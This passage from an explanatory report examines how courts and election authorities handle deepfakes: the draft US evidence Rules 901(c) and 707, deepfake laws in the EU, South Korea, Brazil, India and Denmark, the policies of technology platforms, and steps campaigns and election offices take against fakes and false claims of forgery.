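In one case from the survey, a defendant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audio or video evidence that led to another person's indictment. Grand juries issue indictments before a trial judge examines the evidence, and most evidence rules don't apply to them, so a stricter Rule 901 would probably not have prevented this indictment.

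### Calling genuine evidence fake

In court, as in politics, a party may hope to benefit from the liar's dividend by having jurors doubt a true recording. Mitchell, in an article for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, describes a trial in which a defence lawyer asked a government agent whether AI had manipulated a video. The lawyer could not support the theory when asked, but the court allowed the questions. In another case, a criminal defendant argued that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court let the jury decide how much weight to give the video.

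Judges can be stricter under the existing rules about unfounded suggestions that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because its lawyer had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Mitchell adds that professional conduct rules already forbid lawyers from raising issues with no basis in fact.

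Enforcing these limits matters because general warnings can also do harm. Maura Grossman, a law professor who works on AI evidence, told Thomson Reuters that too much guidance could make jurors cynical about all evidence. But she also doesn't want jurors left to examine recordings themselves without any guidance. The experiments in which a short warning made viewers suspicious of real political videos suggest that she is right to worry about cynicism.

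Judges have also disagreed about what to do with a challenged video. A New York appeals court excluded one as a possible deepfake that had not been sufficiently authenticated. A dissenting judge thought the majority was making parties prove that every video was real. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video, even though the deepfake challenge was credible.

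### What the draft Rule 901(c) would change

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposes changes to the federal rules. It has drafted a new section, Rule 901(c), for evidence that a party says was fabricated with generative AI. Grossman and the retired federal judge Paul Grimm wrote an earlier version, which the committee considered in November 2024, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025).

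Under the current draft, the clerk in the voicemail example would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the message. Calling it a deepfake would not be enough. If he succeeded, the candidate would have to convince the judge that the voicemail was more likely than not authentic. The former employee's recognition of the voice would ordinarily not meet that standard.

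| | Current Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c), after a supported challenge |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine | Whether the recording is more likely than not genuine |
| A witness who recognises the voice | Usually enough | Ordinarily not enough |
| If the judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is genuine | The jury will probably hear it | The jury won't hear it |

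If the judge admitted the voicemail, the clerk could still argue to the jury that it was fake. He would normally have to give notice before the trial, so the candidate had time to respond. A candidate with a real voicemail could then produce the phone that received it, the phone company's records of the call, and the employee who heard it first.

At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department pointed out that if deepfakes are undetectable, nobody can produce the evidence of forgery that the draft rule requires at the start. Technology companies can't solve this for the courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could make it harder for judges to establish whether recordings are genuine.

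Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, replied that circumstances such as the device a recording came from can reveal that it is fake. The clerk might, for instance, have phone records showing that he made no call that day. Such evidence is more useful than a detector's score because it doesn't become obsolete when a new voice generator comes out.

### Who should have to prove what, and who can afford it

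The two-step design is a compromise between two unfair rules. If every party had to prove its recordings were real, a liar could impose heavy costs on an honest opponent just by calling them deepfakes. But a victim of voice cloning might have no remedy if challengers had to prove forgery before the judge would act.

How well the compromise works depends on how much the challenger must show. Furman suggested that a defendant might only need to swear that he was not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would have to find such a statement sufficient. Shapiro feared that the rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely.

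Whether a sworn denial is enough to challenge a recording could matter more than the rest of the rule to people with little money. NAPCO notes that experts' fees can rise sharply in high-profile cases, and even an ordinary fee could exceed the amount at stake in a small claim. If a sworn denial is enough, a tenant with a genuine recording of her landlord's threats may have to pay an expert to defend it. If more is required, a tenant may have to pay an expert to show that her landlord forged a recording of her. Judges could avoid much of this expense by accepting a sworn denial only if it includes specific facts that the other side can check, such as where the speaker was at the time. They could also accept cheap proof of authenticity, such as the phone that made the recording.

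### Whether the existing rules are good enough

Some members of the committee see no need for a new rule. They argue that courts have long dealt with forged signatures, and that parties already call experts when a signature is disputed. Offering forged evidence is also a crime. One member doubted that deepfakes differ in any important way from older forgeries.

Furman replied that deepfakes are very easy to make, very difficult to detect and unusually powerful in front of a jury. Grimm similarly told Law360, in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that more people can now make more convincing fakes than ever before. The federal public defender on the committee also wanted to publish the draft for comment.

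The small number of cases is a good reason not to rush, but it doesn't show that the present rule will work when there are more. The Virginia ruling is the best evidence that it won't, since a witness was enough to defeat a credible challenge. But it is only one case, and the video may well have been genuine. In the survey, a narrow majority of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge wanted new rules, while 82 per cent said they would require some initial evidence before considering such a challenge. They can apparently do that without an amendment.

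### Rule 707 and evidence that AI openly produced

The committee has also drafted Rule 707, which news reports sometimes discuss together with the deepfake rule. It covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial recognition match between a suspect and a man in a photograph. Such evidence may be wrong even when nobody claims it is forged.

A human expert who gave the same opinion as a program would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods. A party might try to avoid that requirement by calling a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to the program's output. It could apply if the clerk wanted to show the jury a detector's score without calling an expert, but it would not help him keep out a cloned voicemail.

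The committee published a first draft in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its result.

Neither rule is close to taking effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) described Rule 901(c) in its May agenda as "prepared, but not approved". Members then decided to consult technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn, and to keep the draft ready in case deepfakes become common. In August, the judiciary requested public comments on other rule changes, but not on Rule 901(c) or Rule 707, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026).

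Furman had said that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer, so December 2029 now looks like the earliest date. Voice cloning will probably have changed a good deal by then. The rule may also never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

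### Louisiana and Canada

States can act sooner. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The lawyer then makes the first check, and can ask the client where a recording came from and whether the original still exists. But a duty on lawyers would not have stopped the *Mendones* plaintiffs, because they represented themselves.

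Canada has tried guidance for judges instead of a new rule. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published non-binding guidelines on digital evidence, which explain how judges can apply existing law both to forged evidence and to false claims of forgery. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the guidelines from a defence lawyer's point of view. A judge should not accept that a recording is synthetic just because the technology exists, or dismiss the claim out of hand, but should decide based on the rest of the evidence.

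The guidelines cite *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which someone claimed that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. The court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected the claim because nothing supported it. The draft Rule 901(c) would lead to the same result. The two approaches differ when a challenger has evidence of forgery, because the Canadian guidelines keep the existing standard of proof. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian lawyers expect to see more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake. Canadian courts may therefore soon have to decide whether the existing standard is enough.

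## Laws in other countries, platform rules and campaign preparation

Several governments outside the United States enforce rules on election deepfakes that an American court would probably strike down. The rules differ mainly in who has to act: the company that makes the generator, the person who posts a fake, the platform that carries it, or the person it imitates.

| | Main duty | Who enforces it | Heaviest penalty |
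|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI companies mark their output, and organisations disclose deepfakes | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | No campaign deepfakes in the last 90 days | Election commission, police and courts | Seven years in prison |
| Brazil | Campaigns label AI content and use no deepfakes | Electoral courts | Loss of candidacy or office |
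| India | Platforms label AI content and obey removal orders within three hours | Government and courts | Platform becomes liable for the post |
| Denmark (2025 proposal) | Nobody shares a realistic imitation of a person without consent | The person imitated, through the courts | Compensation |

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must also tell its audience that AI made or altered it, though a discreet notice is enough for plainly satirical or artistic work. The disclosure rule doesn't apply to people who use AI outside any professional activity, so a party that posts a deepfake of its opponent must disclose it, but a supporter who makes one at home usually doesn't have to.

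These duties began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), an amendment to the Act gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. Cobalt, another law firm, explains that companies don't have to mark material that was circulating before August. Ropes & Gray warns that national authorities may interpret the duties differently.

A voluntary code sets out practical ways to comply with EU rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign it can use it as evidence that they are obeying the law. An early draft asked them to combine watermarks with signed metadata because either can fail on its own.

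The duties are too new to have much of an enforcement record. In posts collected in August 2026, platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that researchers found on risky subjects, which is a discouraging early sign.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how they could harm elections and to reduce the risk, or face fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act lists deepfake labels as one possible measure, but platforms can choose others.

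Enforcement takes much longer than an election campaign. The European Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly because X sold blue ticks that users could mistake for proof of identity. The Commission opened a case about TikTok's handling of the Romanian election 11 days after a court annulled the vote.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must show who paid for it, how much they paid and which election it concerns. Meta and Google considered the rules unworkable and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. A campaign in the EU therefore can't openly buy space on Facebook or YouTube for a deepfake like those depicting James Talarico.

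The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly appeared less than two weeks after the regulation took effect. It spread as an ordinary post, but her campaign could not buy political advertisements on Facebook to correct it. Platform bans on political advertisements do not always work either, and in Brazil in 2024 the advertisements kept appearing on platforms that had banned them.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

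South Korea bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. International IDEA's *Korea, Republic of* describes an exception for deepfakes that encourage people to vote without supporting or opposing anyone.

South Korea's National Election Commission asked for the deletion of 388 deepfakes during the 2024 parliamentary campaign and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential campaign, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. The total for 2026 had passed 10,300 six days before the local elections of 3 June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

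The 27-fold rise between 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of how much more common deepfakes became, because the commission also searched harder for them. It assigned a large monitoring staff to the 2025 election, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*.

Deepfakes accounted for a tiny share of the election commission's deletion requests before the 2024 vote. The Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases* reports 384 requests for deepfakes on the eve of the vote and 72,964 for other unlawful online campaigning, about 190 times as many.

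Few cases go further than deletion. *Deepfakes, real votes*, a report from the 2026 campaign, counted 8,832 deletion requests, 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation. That is about one formal action for every 250 deletion requests, although a single case can involve many posts. Prison sentences may deter a candidate with a career to lose, but they are unlikely to deter someone posting anonymously from abroad.

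Posts can stay online after a deletion request. Lawmaker Jeong Heeyong complained that about 10,000 unlawful posts from four elections between 2022 and 2025 were still online, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. The authorities had detected well over 200,000, so most had apparently been removed. His figure covers every kind of violation, and neither number measures how many people saw a post before it was removed.

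### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, writes the country's detailed election rules and also judges cases under them. It first regulated AI in campaigns before the 2024 local elections. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) kept the duty to label synthetic media in campaign material and added stricter rules:

- From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or promote new AI content showing a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
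- AI companies may not let chatbots rank or recommend candidates, even when a user asks.
- If an accuser would find it too hard to prove that something is a forgery, a judge can order whoever is responsible for it to explain how they used AI and prove that the information is true.
- Platforms must remove copies of a post that the electoral courts have already ordered them to take down, without waiting for a new order.

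Campaigns may not use deepfakes at all, and a candidate who does can lose the registration or the office, according to The Rio Times.

The three-day ban applies when a rebuttal has the least time to work. It would have covered the Slovak recording, which appeared two days before the vote. A platform enforcing the ban has to decide whether AI made a clip, but not whether the clip is deceptive. A politician could still exploit the liar's dividend by calling a genuine recording synthetic and demanding its removal.

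Brazil's rule on proof adds to this risk because a person who leaks a real recording may be unable to prove it is real without exposing its source. The draft American rule on deepfake evidence is safer in this respect because the challenger must first produce some evidence of forgery. But Brazilian judges must give reasons for shifting the burden of proof, so they could also insist on such evidence.

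The best-known test of the rules came in July 2026, when the former president Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest and barred from communicating with the public. An AI avatar with his face and voice addressed his party's convention and endorsed his son Flávio for president. The avatar announced that it was a simulation, and Flávio's campaign argued that a clearly labelled simulation is not a deepfake, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*.

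On 1 September the TSE voted 5–2 for a definition that covers AI media realistic enough to "create, reproduce or alter" the image, voice or speech of any person, living, dead or fictional, according to AP (2026). As quoted, the definition doesn't require that anyone be deceived. In a separate 4–3 vote, the judges declined to punish Flávio Bolsonaro because the convention was a private event held before his candidacy was official.

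Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that more than 50 pending cases could depend on the ruling, including some about simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls. The court settled the definition barely a month before the first round, so campaigns had been preparing for months without knowing exactly what the ban covered.

The court was still issuing orders in the week before the 25 October run-off. On 21 October its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, suspended posts about President Lula after his campaign complained about artificial content on 32 profiles, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The court also barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from publishing false posts until the vote and set a fine of about $20,000 for each one,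 according to Morales's *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote* (2026).

These orders did not produce general compliance. The fact-checking organisation Lupa had counted 1,423 AI-made election posts since 16 August, and 54 per cent had no label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). These roughly 770 unlabelled posts were not necessarily all violations, because the labelling duty falls on those responsible for campaign material. DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) explains that in 2024 other people's posts came under ordinary civil and criminal law. The resolution also exempts private messages and closed groups, where fakes are hard to count.

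A month after the court approved the ban on voting advice, chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?", according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

### India and Denmark

Since February 2026, India has required platforms to label realistic AI content and to remove unlawful material within three hours of a government or court order, down from 36 hours. The country's Election Commission had already told parties in 2024 to remove deepfakes from their own accounts within three hours of learning about them.

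Three hours is a short time to establish the facts. In Slovakia, fact-checkers needed about six hours to publish their findings on the fake recording. A platform with half that time will mostly have to trust whoever issued the order. Far fewer people see the fake if the order is correct, but the platform has little opportunity to object to a mistaken order, and the risk of losing its legal protection strongly discourages it from trying.

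Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to use copyright law instead. People could demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, voice or body and claim compensation, with an exception for parody and satire. This would protect election clerks and journalists as well as candidates, and victims would not have to prove an effect on the election. But somebody would have to notice the fake and complain, and compensation after polling day can't recover a lost vote. The proposal also would not help against the staged video of torn ballots in Pennsylvania, because it imitated nobody.

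### Whether governments use these rules against critics

The main objection to such laws is that people in power, or officials they appoint, may decide which attacks on them count as deepfakes. Actual cases already support this concern.

A São Paulo electoral court ordered the removal of an AI video that an opposition politician had posted. It showed the state's governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, as Chucky, the murderous doll from a series of horror films. OECD's *Brazilian Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Political Attack Video* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the grounds as negative propaganda and undisclosed use of AI. The missing label may have been a real violation, but few voters can have mistaken the video for real footage.

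In India, the opposition Congress party posted a video in September 2025 in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolded him in a dream. The Patna High Court ordered its removal even though it carried an AI label. South Korea's election commission filed its first complaint against makers of election deepfakes in May 2025, over three people who had shown presidential candidates in prison uniforms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. One of the main candidates, Lee Jae-myung, was facing several criminal trials at the time. Such a picture could make someone think he was already in prison, but cartoonists have long made the same point in drawings.

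Brazilian judges have tried to separate opinion from invented fact. In an August 2026 ruling, the TSE (2026) explained that criticism expresses a judgement or a rhetorical association, while a factual accusation alleges specific, verifiable conduct. Under that test, drawing a governor as a doll is criticism, while a fake video of him taking a bribe is an accusation. The test is harder to apply to a video by the account Brasil Sátira do Poder that showed Flávio Bolsonaro with the banker Daniel Vorcaro. OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that the court treated the video as harmful misinformation, although the account's name includes the Portuguese word for satire.

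None of this proves that the governments passed the laws to silence critics, and Brazil's court has acted on complaints from both Lula's side and the Bolsonaros'. The danger depends a good deal on procedure. When platforms remove certain posts on their own initiative, Brazil's rules require them to tell the user why and offer an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post. Users have much less protection when a government ministry issues an order that platforms must obey within three hours.

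Rules about money interfere less with criticism. The free speech group ARTIGO 19 (2026) points out that Brazil's ban on paying people to post political content, including through contests with prizes, does not apply to spontaneous posts. Such a rule would have addressed the undisclosed payments to influencers in Romania without requiring anyone to judge whether a video was true.

### What technology companies promised

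At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. They promised to develop watermarks and origin records, look for deceptive election deepfakes on their services and respond to them, and tell the public about their policies. The accord was voluntary and had no penalties.

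A year later, a review by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, found that the accord had no independent check and that companies had often reported too little for outsiders to judge their progress. Some failures were visible anyway. Five months after X signed, its owner, Elon Musk, reposted the fake Kamala Harris advertisement, and in late 2025 Google and Meta were still leaving content from their own generators unlabelled.

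Platforms' current rules depend heavily on honest users. YouTube and TikTok require people to disclose realistic AI content. According to training material from the TSE, Meta adds an "AI info" label to a political advertisement if the advertiser ticks a box declaring that AI created or altered it. A campaign that wants credit for openness will tick the box, but the platform has to find undisclosed fakes itself.

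AI companies can refuse to make fakes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT rejected about 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Many of the people asking probably wanted a joke, and some will have used another generator. In August 2026 ElevenLabs agreed with Brazil's electoral court (TSE) to create a list of "prohibited voices" belonging to candidates and election authorities, according to the court's *Eleições 2026* (2026).

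A list of prohibited voices might have delayed the fake Biden call, since the magician who made the recording used ElevenLabs. It would be less of an obstacle now that good voice-cloning models run on a laptop. Such lists are also hard to extend to every council candidate and polling-place manager, who need protection as much as a president does.

Some tools help politicians find fakes after publication. In March 2026 YouTube began offering its likeness detection system to a group of officials, candidates and journalists. Users prove their identity and supply a video of their face. The system then searches new uploads for that face and shows them possible matches. They can ask YouTube to remove a fake, but YouTube decides whether to do so and takes parody into account.

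The search solves part of the problem that general detectors can't, because it looks for one known face and the person it belongs to reviews the results. They can usually tell at once whether they gave a speech. But the tool can't find fakes on Telegram or in phone calls, and a politician could request the removal of real footage by claiming it is fake. YouTube needs to check these requests as carefully as it checks the videos.

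### Preparing for a fake

An election office can prepare for the most predictable forgeries, such as fake announcements of a changed polling date, a cancelled vote or a candidate's withdrawal. The first step is to give voters one official place to check and publicise it in advance. A website on a government domain is better than a social media account with a tick that anyone can buy. Printing the address on polling cards would also reach people who don't follow politics online.

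Voters who ask a chatbot about an election may never see an official website. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* found that, in tests on Brazil's 2026 election, only 12 per cent of chatbot answers directed users to official sources such as the electoral court or party websites. Perplexity cited sources in 92 per cent of its answers but also had the highest rate of invented information, at 15 per cent. For example, it wrongly stated that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026. Election offices could ask AI companies to direct users with questions about voting to the offices' websites, which would probably help more people than another warning about deepfakes.

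The best check against impersonation is to hang up and call the person back on a number already on file. Caller ID is not enough, since the organiser of the Biden robocall made it show somebody else's number. In 2025 the FBI also advised agreeing on a secret word in advance. A county might require a call-back for any instruction to close a polling place, move ballots or share a password, so that staff don't have to judge whether a voice sounds right.

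No experiment has measured how many attacks call-backs prevent in elections, but two cases show why they are useful. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. A call to a known number at head office would very likely have prevented the transfer. That September, Senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. Cardin became suspicious only when the caller asked strange political questions, and the State Department then confirmed it was not Kuleba. A call-back before the meeting would have exposed even an impostor who avoided such questions.

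### Advance warnings and quick rebuttals

Warning people about a specific false claim before they encounter it is sometimes called prebunking. On 2 March 2022, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering. When one appeared two weeks later, Zelenskyy quickly posted his own video denying it. The fake failed, but it was so crude that it might have failed even without the warning.

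The evidence on countering claims of election fraud is better. After the 2022 elections in the United States and Brazil, a team including the political scientists John Carey and Brendan Nyhan tested messages explaining how officials keep elections secure, and found that they increased confidence in the results and reduced belief in fraud. The messages were about the voting system, not deepfakes, so they are most relevant to fakes like the Russian video of torn ballots.

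A good warning gives people a fact they can use, such as "Polling day is Friday and will not change; check this website if you hear otherwise." Unlike the general warnings that made viewers suspicious of real videos, a warning about the date gives voters no reason to doubt a genuine recording of a candidate. But officials have to guess the lie in advance, and they cannot guess every confession a forger might invent.

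Campaigns have to rebut the rest quickly. Officials in Bucks County had genuine envelopes to compare with the torn-ballot video. Campaigns can similarly keep full recordings of their candidate's speeches and interviews, so that they can quickly produce the original of an edited clip. They can also find out beforehand whom to contact at each platform and local newspaper, and decide who has authority to issue a denial late at night.

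The rebuttal must also reach the people who saw the fake. In the earlier example of an electorate of one million, a fake switched 1,200 votes. Suppose a correction reaches 40 per cent of those 1,200 people and wins back half of the people it reaches, roughly the reduction that specific warnings achieved for the John Carter deepfake. The number of votes it recovers is:

1,200 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 240

The fake still switches 960 votes. If the correction reached 80 per cent of them, it would recover 480. Campaigns should therefore ask platforms to show the correction to everyone who viewed the fake, because a press release can't reach all of them. If only a few hundred people have seen the fake, reporting it privately to the platform is probably wiser than holding a press conference, which would expose many more people to the story.
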